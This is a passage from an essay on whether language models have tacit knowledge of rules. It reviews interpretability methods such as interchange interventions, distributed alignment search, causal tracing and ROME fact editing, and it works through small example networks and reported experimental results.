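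Some properties need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months likewise. In two of these models, changing the circular pattern affected the answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. A circle lies in a plane, so no single direction can capture it. But this need not count against tacit knowledge. A mechanism that turned every vector in the plane by two-sevenths of a circle would give the right answer for all seven days, including the step from Saturday to Monday. The inputs would share the property of lying on that circle, and Davies's constraint does not require a syntactic property to be a single number.

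## How can a shared cause be found inside a network?

Inputs can share a cluster or a direction and still go through separate mechanisms, as the strings beginning with "b" do in the list-like reading network. To establish causal systematicity, we need evidence about what produces the outputs. The usual method is to copy part of a network's state from one run into another and check whether the output changes as a proposed rule predicts.

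### Why decoding is not enough

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that shows how decoding can mislead. It takes in a number x and gives back the same number. Its three hidden units have activations of x, 0 and x, and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

A probe can recover x from h₁ without error, but h₁ has a weight of 0 to the output, so changing its activation has no effect on the output. Only h₃ carries the effect of x to the output. Because h₁ and h₃ have the same activation in every ordinary run, a probe can't distinguish the two units. We can distinguish them only by changing one while holding the other fixed.

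Deleting a state shows whether the output depends on it, but deletion can make a list look like a set of rules, as it did with the speaker whose memory cells needed nutrients. We also need to check that changing the state changes the outputs in a fitting way. An *interchange intervention*, which some researchers call activation patching, tests this.

### Copying a first letter

Both "bam" and "den" are among the 125 strings in the reading example. To give the Syst-like network a state to copy, we can put a middle unit on each of its 15 connections, with a weight of 1 on either side. It still pronounces every string correctly. Suppose we think that the five middle units for first letters carry the first letter and nothing else. We can test this in four steps:

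1. Run the network on "bam", the source, and record the five activations. The unit for "b" is at 1 and the other four are at 0.
2. Run the network on "den", the base, and overwrite the same five units with the recorded values. This turns the unit for "b" on and the unit for "d" off.
3. Let the run continue and note the output.
4. Compare it with what the letter-sound rules predict for a string with the first letter of "bam" and the rest of "den", which is the sound of "ben".

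The network pronounces "ben", as predicted.

The list-like network can't do this if we copy whole units. The middle unit for "ben" is off in both runs, so copying units can't turn it on. Depending on which units we copy, the network pronounces "den", "bam", both at once, or nothing.

### Causal abstraction and interchange accuracy

One successful swap could be luck. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use many swaps to test whether a network implements a simple procedure. They write the procedure as a causal model, which is a set of variables and what determines each one's value. For the letter-sound rules, the model has one inner variable per letter, and each variable determines one sound. An alignment assigns a part of the network to each variable and specifies which activations stand for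 which values.

The causal model is a *causal abstraction* of the network if we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate and then intervene on the model. If N is the network, M the causal model, i an intervention and τ the translation from activations to values, the condition is

τ(N with i, run on x) = M with τ(i), run on τ(x)

for every input x and every intervention i. Trained networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers report *interchange accuracy*, the proportion of swaps that give the output the causal model predicts.

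The 125 strings form 125 × 125 = 15,625 pairs of a base and a source. The Syst-like network gives the predicted output for all of them. In a fifth of the pairs, both strings begin with the same letter, so the rules predict no change. Copying nothing would therefore score 20%, and no choice of whole units in the list-like network scores higher.

### Distributed alignment search

In a network with distributed representations, whole units are often the wrong thing to copy. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network whose two inputs are each 0 or 1 and whose output should be positive only if both are 1. Its hidden units mix the inputs:

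h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8. Suppose we copy h₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) to test whether it carries the first input. If it does, the rule predicts a positive output, because both inputs should now count as 1. But the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26.

The hidden weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate the hidden vector back, copy its first coordinate, and rotate it forward again, the output is 0.08, which is positive as predicted. The network has the right causal structure in the rotated-back coordinates rather than in its single units.

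In this case we could work out the rotation from the weights. *Distributed alignment search* finds a rotation through the same kind of gradual adjustment used to train networks. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only the rotation, to bring the results of the swaps closer to the causal model's predictions. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of coordinates to copy, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns the number of coordinates.

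Geiger and colleagues tried the search on a network that takes in four objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their causal model works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, the best of three searches reached 100% accuracy on the swaps used to fit it. Searching through groups of whole units reached at most 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. A second search inside the subspace for "the first pair matches" could not recover which object came first. The network therefore seems to have a state that pairs of different objects share just because they match, much as Davies required.

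A second experiment also gave a perfect score but led to a different conclusion. A version of BERT had to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". The search found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implies the other, but it split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. A later layer could therefore still be working out the answer separately for each pair, as List would.

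### A list with a perfect score

The reading example shows that a search over rotations can give a list-like network a perfect score. In that network's middle layer, we can define one direction for each first letter, with equal weights on the 25 units whose strings begin with it. If we copy the components along these five directions from "bam" into "den", the unit for "den" falls from 1 to 0.96. The other 24 units for strings beginning with "d" fall to −0.04, and the 25 for strings beginning with "b" rise to 0.04.

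The output unit for an initial b sound adds up 25 activations of 0.04 and gets 1. The unit for an initial d sound gets 0.96 − 24 × 0.04 = 0. The changes cancel out for the other two sounds, so the network pronounces "ben". The same five directions work for all 15,625 pairs, so the interchange accuracy is 100%.

A swap tests only what happens after the copied state. From the middle layer onwards, the list-like network does treat all the strings beginning with "b" alike, because one output unit adds up their contributions. Up to that point, it uses 25 separate units. A network can therefore get a perfect score even if the first part of the process has no common cause. One might also object, though this matters less, that the swap puts the layer in a state it never enters by itself, since these units turn negative totals into zero. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions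 on neural networks* (2025) is about such states.

### Several explanations for one network

The causal answer to Quine's challenge works only if the facts inside a system favour one account over its rivals. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this condition in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained the networks on "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

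Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each. They first listed every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to output, and kept those that do the task perfectly on their own. They then labelled each unit with a logical operation, such as "and", that fits its activations. This gave 85 circuits with an average of 536 labellings each, or 45,543 explanations. They also started from two logical formulas for the task and looked for units that match the intermediate steps. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each formula.

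Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from formulas. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but this effect levelled off after four operations. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

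Counting these explanations makes some of them seem more incompatible than they are. Méloux and colleagues list the results for another small network in full, and two of its formulas place their steps in the same two units, with the labels 0 and 1 swapped. Two labellings of one circuit differ only in what the output unit would do if both units feeding it were at 0. None of the four possible inputs sets both units to 0, but an experimenter could force them to 0 and see which labelling is right. Other disagreements are harder to dismiss, such as which of two units carries a given step.

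Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation didn't single out one circuit, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation. Quine had made much the same complaint about choosing between grammars. Méloux and colleagues admit that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

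Davies's account does not require a unique explanation, however. Suppose ten explanations fit a reading network equally well but disagree about how it handles final letters. If all ten give it a single mechanism for initial "b", the network tacitly knows that rule, whichever explanation is right. The results of Méloux and colleagues would undermine this claim only if some of the explanations that fit included a common cause for the pattern and others did not. This is hard to judge for "exclusive or", because the task has only four possible inputs and therefore few transitions that could share a cause.

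### Translations that contain the answers

A rotation is a fairly restricted way to translate activations into the variables of a causal model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if we allow any reversible translation. They prove that every procedure for a task then counts as a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

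- We could number the possible inputs one by one, as we could all finite strings of text.
- Different inputs lead to different states in every layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has a state that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the procedure.
- The network gets the task right.

The theorem covers only swaps, in which every copied value comes from a run on a real input.

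The reading example shows why this is possible. If every string produces a different state, a flexible enough translation can have a separate entry for each combination of parts. For a first part from "bam" and a second part from "den", the entry can be any state that makes the network pronounce "ben", and the third assumption guarantees that there is one. The swaps then all give the right output, but only because the translation itself contains a list of answers.

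Sutter and colleagues also tried this in practice by training a second, reversible network to translate. On the task with four objects, rotations had worked well only in the early layers, but the flexible translation worked in all three layers. It also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

The next experiment used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, here "Juana". The proposed procedure has one inner variable, for the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest models learned the task. But the flexible translation achieved perfect accuracy on models of every size while their weights were still random and they could not do the task. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the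 network succeeds at the task.

Rotations gave more sensible results, with accuracy rising as the largest model learned the task and coming close to perfect only once training was complete. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify concluding from this that the model represents the order of the names linearly, though they find it tempting. They also note that rotations were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that even a rotation may add something the model lacks. Geiger and colleagues had seen a hint of this in random networks, where their search gained nothing when the network was small but became more accurate when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input.

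### Misleading subspaces

A search restricted to a single direction can also go wrong. In the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues, suppose the base input is 1, which gives hidden activations (1, 0, 1), and the source input is 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). We copy the component along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally from the source into the base. This sets their average to its value in the source and preserves the difference between them, so the hidden activations become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had copied h₃.

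Yet h₁ never affects the output, and h₂, which can, is 0 in every ordinary run. The swap has used the information in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero. Makelov and colleagues point out that in a network this small, we could choose new axes that make the misleading direction look genuine. They argue that in their real cases, this would mean mixing activations from different components of the model.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier work had traced how the model does this task and found that one MLP layer played no significant part in it. They still searched that layer for a direction encoding the order of the names, and did the same in the residual stream at that point. They then measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100%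 means that the model, on average, came to prefer the wrong name.

| What they copied | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its inactive part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its inactive part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

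The inactive part is the part that cannot affect anything later in the model. At least 2,304 of the MLP layer's 3,072 dimensions are inactive. Removing the inactive part took away most of the effect in the MLP layer but little of it in the residual stream. Copying the whole MLP layer also slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name, which is hard to explain if the layer normally carries the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues conclude that, of the two directions, only the one in the residual stream is genuine. They link the same illusion to methods for editing facts stored in a model.

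According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and others replied in 2024 that explanations found by distributed alignment search are still useful because they let us predict and manipulate a model's behaviour. This may be enough for an engineer, but tacit knowledge is supposed to explain what a system does when nobody intervenes, and a pathway that is always off in ordinary runs can't explain that.

### What would count as a real test

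The most obvious safeguard is to restrict the translation. A researcher who decides in advance to use only rotations of a few dimensions cannot hide a whole list in the translation. But the example of the list with a perfect score shows that this restriction isn't enough by itself.

Testing on new inputs helps more. Sutter and colleagues found that the flexible translation failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Suppose we use only 100 of the strings to look for the five first-letter directions in the list-like network. The units for the other 25 strings stay off in every run, so we can't learn which first letter each of those units belongs to, and we have no reason to expect the directions to work for those strings. In the Syst-like network, the same five units serve every string, so they pass the test on the other 25 as long as the 100 strings include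 every first letter.

The new inputs have to be new in the right respect. New pairings of familiar names would not have exposed the failure that Sutter and colleagues found. Geiger and colleagues report scores for the four-object task on the swaps used for fitting, whereas *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) reports scores for its alignments on held-out swaps.

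Researchers can use specificity checks to guard against misleading subspaces. They can remove the inactive part of a direction, copy the whole component for comparison, and confirm that other properties don't change. They can also search for an invented pattern that they have no reason to expect the network to use. If the search does just as well on that pattern, its success with the real one is little evidence that the network uses it. Sutter and colleagues mention an earlier study that applied this kind of control, first developed for probes, to causal abstraction.

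Damaging a network can show what happens before the copied state, which swaps don't test. Budding holds that an attribution of tacit knowledge should let us predict the effects of targeted interventions. Removing a middle unit from the Syst-like reading network spoils one sound in 25 strings, while removing one from the list-like network loses one whole string. Such a prediction is more convincing if the researcher makes it before doing the damage and identifies the part to damage without using the results.

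### How accurate is accurate enough?

Geiger and colleagues treat causal abstraction as a matter of degree and do not set a minimum score. No single minimum would suit every task, because the score from copying nothing varies between tasks. An accuracy of 60% is three times that baseline in the reading example, but only slightly better than guessing on a true-or-false task.

An average also doesn't show which swaps fail. Suppose a reading network has rules for four of the first letters but uses a separate unit for each of the 25 strings beginning with "d", and its first-letter units are off for those strings. If we copy the first-letter units, the swaps work for all 10,000 pairs in which neither string begins with "d". They also give the right output for the 625 pairs in which both do, because nothing changes. They fail for the other 5,000, so the interchange accuracy is 68%. The network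 has four perfect rules and lacks the fifth, but the average alone looks like weak evidence for rules. If only "den" had a unit of its own, the accuracy would be 98.6%, and the failures would all involve that string. Researchers should therefore report the accuracy for each letter, or for each value of whatever variable they are testing.

Failures spread evenly over the whole pattern suggest instead that the copied state is only one of several causes. Makelov and colleagues note that several components of a model often contribute to the same signal. If one component always supplied half of the model's preference for an answer, copying it would hardly ever change the answer, and the interchange accuracy could be close to 0%. A common cause in Davies's sense has to help produce every transition in the pattern, but it need not be sufficient for any of them. To detect such a cause, we have to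 measure how far each swap moves the output, as well as how often the answer changes.

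## Do language models store each fact in a shared mechanism?

Budding's main evidence that language models are causally systematic comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Meng and colleagues looked for the part of a model that makes it complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They then changed weights in that part to insert false facts, and the model usually gave the false answers to reworded prompts too.

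### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues divide a fact into a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (being located in) and an object (Seattle). To find where a model recalls the object, they use a method called causal tracing, which takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activation vectors.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and run the model again. This usually spoils the answer.
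3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one of the recorded vectors and see how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

The last run is an interchange intervention whose source is the undamaged run.

They tested this on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the normal runs and 8.5% in the noisy ones. Putting back a vector from a late layer at the end of the prompt recovered much of the lost probability, as one would expect, because the model computes its answer from the vectors there. Putting back a vector from the middle layers at the last token of the subject, "Needle", also had a large effect, raising the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average at layer 15.

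The MLP layers at that token seem to contribute more than the attention layers. Restoring the increments from ten neighbouring MLP layers raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. Restoring the increment from one MLP layer barely changed the probability, so the information seems to build up over several layers. When Meng and colleagues froze the MLP layers at "Needle" in their noisy state, restoring a vector from a lower layer lost its effect, which suggests that the vector normally acts through those MLP layers.

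They concluded that the middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject while the model processes the subject's name, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. The pattern has exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player".

### Rewriting a memory

Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that MLP layers work as key-value memories, in which the activations of a layer's units are a key and the layer's second set of weights retrieves the associated value. Budding notes that some keys matched recognisable patterns, such as television series or time ranges. Geva and colleagues looked at units one by one. Meng and colleagues instead treat the whole list of activations as a key k and the second set of weights as a matrix W that stores many key-value pairs at once, so that Wk ≈ v for each pair.

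If this is right, it should be possible to insert a new fact by adding one pair. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), does so in three steps:

1. Find a key k\* for the subject, by running the model on the subject's name after various random openings and averaging the activations at its last token.
2. Find a value v\* for the new answer. A search adjusts the layer's output until the model completes the prompt with, say, "Paris", while a penalty discourages changes to what it predicts after "The Space Needle is a".
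3. Change the weights so that k\* retrieves v\*, disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises which keys occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the new value and the old one. The edit is "rank-one" because the matrix it adds is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

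The formula is easier to read if we ignore C. The edit then changes the layer's output for any other key k by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*·k) / (k\*·k\*)

where the dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the products. If k is at right angles to k\*, nothing changes. If it overlaps with k\* a tenth as much as k\* does with itself, it gets a tenth of the change. So the edit should affect every prompt that produces nearly the same key and few others.

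Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They made one edit at a time, testing 7,500 cases on GPT-2 XL and 2,000 on GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. For the original prompt and its paraphrases, they counted how often the new answer was more probable than the old one. They also used prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is correct, and counted how often that answer stayed more probable than the new one. The table compares ROME with fine-tuning, which is ordinary training on the new statement.

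| Model | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Edited models also wrote new text that fitted the false fact. After the edit about Curie, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine but still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy.

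Meng and colleagues edited both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and ran causal traces on two smaller versions of GPT-2 and on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights. The traces looked broadly similar in all of them. Budding says in her preprint that they analysed only GPT-J, so her evidence is a little broader than she suggests, although all these models are now old and small.

### Why the edits suggest a common factor

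Editing a causal common factor should change the model's answers to every wording of a fact and leave its other answers unchanged. Edits made with ROME come close to this pattern, so Budding concludes that the edited MLP layer functions as "a kind of causal common factor". She calls the evidence compelling but preliminary because ROME scores below 100% on both measures.

Editing accounts for only a small part of the imperfect scores for similar subjects. The unedited GPT-2 XL already preferred the false answer in 21.9% of these cases, and editing lowered its score by only 2.7 points. GPT-J's score fell by 4.1 points. The paraphrase score somewhat overstates the effect of editing, because it counts an answer as changed if the new object is even slightly more probable than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points for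 the original prompt, but by only 62.7 for paraphrases.

The design of the edit also guarantees part of its success with paraphrases. Prompts that differ only after the subject's name, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle can be found in", produce the same key. CounterFact's paraphrases keep the subject's name but often put unrelated text before it, which changes the key. ROME allows for this by averaging over random openings. The design does not guarantee that the later layers will extract the new answer under each wording of the relation. They usually do, so there seems to be a point in the model where one change can alter the answer under nearly all the wordings.

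### A new cause or an old one?

An edit can create a common cause. Suppose we want the list-like reading network, with its 125 middle units, to give initial "b" a d sound. We add one unit that turns on for initial "b", with a weight of −1 to the output for an initial b sound and a weight of 1 to the output for an initial d sound. The network now reads "bat" as "dat". The edit changes all 25 strings that begin with "b" and none of the other 100, so it would get perfect scores for both generalisation and specificity. But the network used a separate unit for each of those 25 strings before the edit, and it still does, with the new unit's effect added to theirs.

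*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that ROME likewise edits a weight matrix by adding a new matrix to it. This leaves a pattern in the weights that can reveal the edited layer. In that layer, the new value replaces the old one for the subject's key. But the other layers still make their old contributions, and ROME searches for a v\* that produces the new answer despite them. The edit therefore shows that the layer can control the answer, but not that it normally does.

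Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best where tracing locates the fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and tried editing each one at nine layers. At layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits in this model, stronger tracing effects went with slightly less successful edits (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. The results were similar for GPT-2 XL and for another set of facts.

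There was little variation for tracing to explain, because almost every edit worked. On a scale where 100% means that the new answer became certain, edits averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last. If we can insert a fact almost anywhere, a successful edit at one layer does not show that the model stored the old fact there. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also tried erasing facts, where the old fact's location ought to matter more, but tracing was again hardly any help.

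Hase and colleagues think causal tracing still shows where a model carries information about a fact, whereas editing shows where we can best intervene to change the answer. Budding accepts that tracing may not locate common factors reliably, and adds that a factor may span several layers. That would be compatible with Davies's account, since a group of layers can be a common factor as long as it helps produce the answer for every wording.

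Tracing, combined with the structure of the transformer, supports her conclusion better than the edits do. For prompts that begin with "The Space Needle", the model does exactly the same computation up to "Needle", and tracing indicates that its answers about the location normally depend on that computation. So the answers to these differently worded prompts have a common cause. But prompts about the tower's height or architect also share that cause, so it may belong to the Space Needle in general and not to the fact that it is in Seattle.

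### Ripple effects

If a factor belonged to one fact only, changing it should not change other facts about the same subject. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, using RippleEdits, a benchmark of 4,000 edits. They also tested whether an edit changes the model's answers about what follows from the new fact. They scored only successful edits and questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. The table gives ROME's results for GPT-2 XL, with examples for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

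| What the test checks | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the subject stay the same | Prince's mother | 37.6% |
| Logical consequences change | The new sibling's siblings include Prince | 26.5% |
| The new fact combines with facts about the object | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% |
| The new fact combines with facts about another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |

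Across three editing methods and several models, the average scores over all tests ranged from 38% to 66%. When Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that", instead of editing the weights, LLaMA scored 29 points higher than with ROME. The model could work out many of the consequences of a fact in its prompt that it missed when the fact was edited into its weights.

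Models' failures to update the consequences of an edited fact are weak evidence against tacit knowledge. Questions about a sibling's profession do not belong to the pattern "Prince's sibling is ...", so they need not share its cause. They also require the model to chain two facts, which may fail for other reasons. If Syst revised her rule for reading "b" but kept spelling as before, we would not say that she had no rule for reading it.

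The first row of the table is more damaging. After an edit to one fact about a subject, GPT-2 XL kept fewer than four in ten of the other facts about that subject that it had answered correctly. The high specificity that Budding relies on comes from tests with other subjects, so it could not have revealed this loss. Either the edit is clumsy, or the state it changes helps with many relations. However, edits nearly always carried over to other names for the same subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for Prince, with scores of at least 86.8% in every setting. This goes beyond CounterFact's paraphrases and suggests that different names can lead to the same state, or at least to similar ones.

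*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated part of the benchmark with newer models. It compared LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5, which generate text from left to right, with models that generate it by filling in masked words. The masked models did as well as the other two or better. However, the averages were based on different numbers of successful edits, from 18 to 99, so the comparison doesn't show that one kind of model stores facts in a more connected way.

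### The reversal curse

A fact can also fail to carry over when its order is reversed. Meng and colleagues found that their edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a separate edit. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the same limitation in ordinary training.

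They invented 30 facts about fictitious celebrities for each direction, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and trained models on 30 wordings of each. Some facts always had the name first and others always had the description first. They then asked about them in both directions. The results for the largest version of GPT-3 were:

| Order in training | Same order in the question | Reverse order |
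|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Models trained on sentences that put the name before the description gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one when prompted with the description. Larger models, more data and extra examples in both orders did not help. The same kind of model can still infer "B is A" if the prompt contains "A is B". Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a parent of 79% of them, but named the child only 33% of the time when given the parent. This evidence is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data.

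Evans treated learning as evidence about causes. If a single state caused the answers in both directions, learning a fact in one direction should have taught the models the other. So the experiment is good evidence that these models had no such state. It is not evidence against a separate common factor for each direction, and the rules Davies had in mind often run in only one direction. Syst's rule takes her from the letter "b" to its sound, but not from the sound to the letter. A model that completes "The Space Needle is in" might therefore tacitly know a one-way rule even if it can't name the tower when asked about landmarks in Seattle.

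The reversal curse also depends on how a model learns. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. A new way of fine-tuning Llama then raised its score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and these models did far better on reversal tasks. But training in both directions could give a model two one-way mechanisms, so a good score would not establish that the two directions have a common cause.

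### Is a single fact a rule?

A model with a separate mechanism for each fact would be a list of facts, even if it handled every paraphrase. If one mechanism handles every wording of "The Space Needle is in Seattle", Budding counts this as tacit knowledge of a semantic rule. But List could similarly use his entry for "bat" whether the word is in print, in capitals or in handwriting. The entry would then be a common cause of many transitions from different-looking inputs, and List would be causally systematic relative to the pattern "inputs that spell 'bat' get the sound of 'bat'". He would still know none of the 15 letter-sound rules.

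Evans and Davies were interested in factors that combine, like the 20 states behind Evans's 100 sentences. Facts could have a similar structure. Ten countries and ten relations, such as "capital of" and "language of", make 100 facts. A model could have a separate mechanism for each fact, or it could have 20 factors, one for each country and one for each relation. The factor for France would then help with all ten relations, and the factor for "capital of" would help with all ten countries.

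The comparison is imperfect, because facts are more arbitrary than meanings or sounds. Someone who knows what "a" and "F" mean can work out what "Fa" means, even if she has never seen it, but nobody can work out the capital of France from the words "France" and "capital". The model has to learn "Paris" separately, wherever it stores it. At most, then, one factor could supply many properties of France, and another could select the capital from the properties of any country. The "capital of" factor would be general, but the properties it selects from would still have to come from something like a list.

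### One map for each relation

Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for general factors of this kind. They asked whether a single formula could describe how a model gets from a subject to its object, for all the subjects of one relation. If s is the vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and o is the final vector from which the model reads its answer, their formula is

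o ≈ βW<sub>r</sub>s + b<sub>r</sub>

The matrix W<sub>r</sub> and the vector b<sub>r</sub> depend only on the relation, so for "plays the instrument" they are the same for every musician. W<sub>r</sub> was calculated by working out how small changes in s would alter o for each of eight subjects, then averaging the results. The number β corrects this method's tendency to underestimate how much o changes.

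They then applied the formula to new subjects. If the model had processed each musician differently after the middle layers, a formula based on eight of them would have worked poorly for the rest. Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts, using only those the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the formula matched the model's answer for a majority of subjects. It did much worse when they applied it to the subject's original embedding, so the earlier layers must first add the relevant information. For some relations, such as the chief executive of a company, the formula failed even though the model answered correctly.

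The formula also allows a test by revision, which Davies considered more informative than a test by damage. If the model answers "trumpet" for Miles Davis and "guitar" for Cat Stevens, solving the formula backwards gives the change to Miles Davis's vector that should make the model answer "guitar" for him too. Hernandez and colleagues report that such changes can control the model's output. This supports the view that the model uses a shared mechanism to get the instrument from a musician's vector, at least for one wording of the relation.

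More recent work suggests that the method missed some of the structure. With more examples for each relation, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found that linear probes could recover answers from the subject's vector across several categories. Each right answer scored 1 if the probe ranked it first, 1/2 if second, and so on. The average was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films, far better than chance. But these scores do not show whether the model uses the information.

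### Contributions that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, looked at the components that produce an answer. They mostly studied Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion weights. Because the final vector is a sum of everything the layers have added, they could calculate how much each attention head (one of the operations that run side by side in an attention layer) directly raises or lowers the score of each possible answer. They found heads of several kinds:

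- *Subject heads* attend to the subject and retrieve its properties, whatever the question. For example, a prompt that asks for Michael Jordan's country still makes one of them promote "basketball".
- *Relation heads* attend to the relation and promote many answers of the right type, whatever the subject. Asked for a capital, they promote many cities.
- *Mixed heads* do both.

MLP layers also promote answers of the right type. The contributions add up, as in this example with invented numbers for "The Colosseum is in the country of":

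| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Neither kind of head settles the answer alone, but only "Italy" gets support from both.

A relation head helps to produce the answers for many subjects, which is closer to Davies's structure than a separate mechanism for each fact would be. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the activity of the main relation heads, the model did no worse on average, as we should expect if these heads do the same thing for every subject. But the rule they seem to embody is only that a question about a country gets a country as its answer, and even this oversimplifies, since one head is important for both sports and countries. The formula that Hernandez and colleagues found for a relation may summarise the combined effect of several heads. If so, the common factor for "capital of"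 is a group of components, some of which also belong to other groups.

No attention head is specific to France in the way that some heads are specific to relations. The best candidate for a factor shared by facts about France is the vector at "France" after the MLP layers have enriched it, since heads for different relations all read from it. This would also help to explain why editing one fact about a subject with ROME disturbs others, since the edit changes a state that every question about the subject depends on. To test this, we could copy the vector for Germany into prompts about France and see whether the model's answers about the capital and the language both change.

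The evidence for combined factors also has limits. Chughtai and colleagues wrote their set of facts by hand, and they counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten most probable tokens. They found similar mechanisms in a brief look at GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia, but their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

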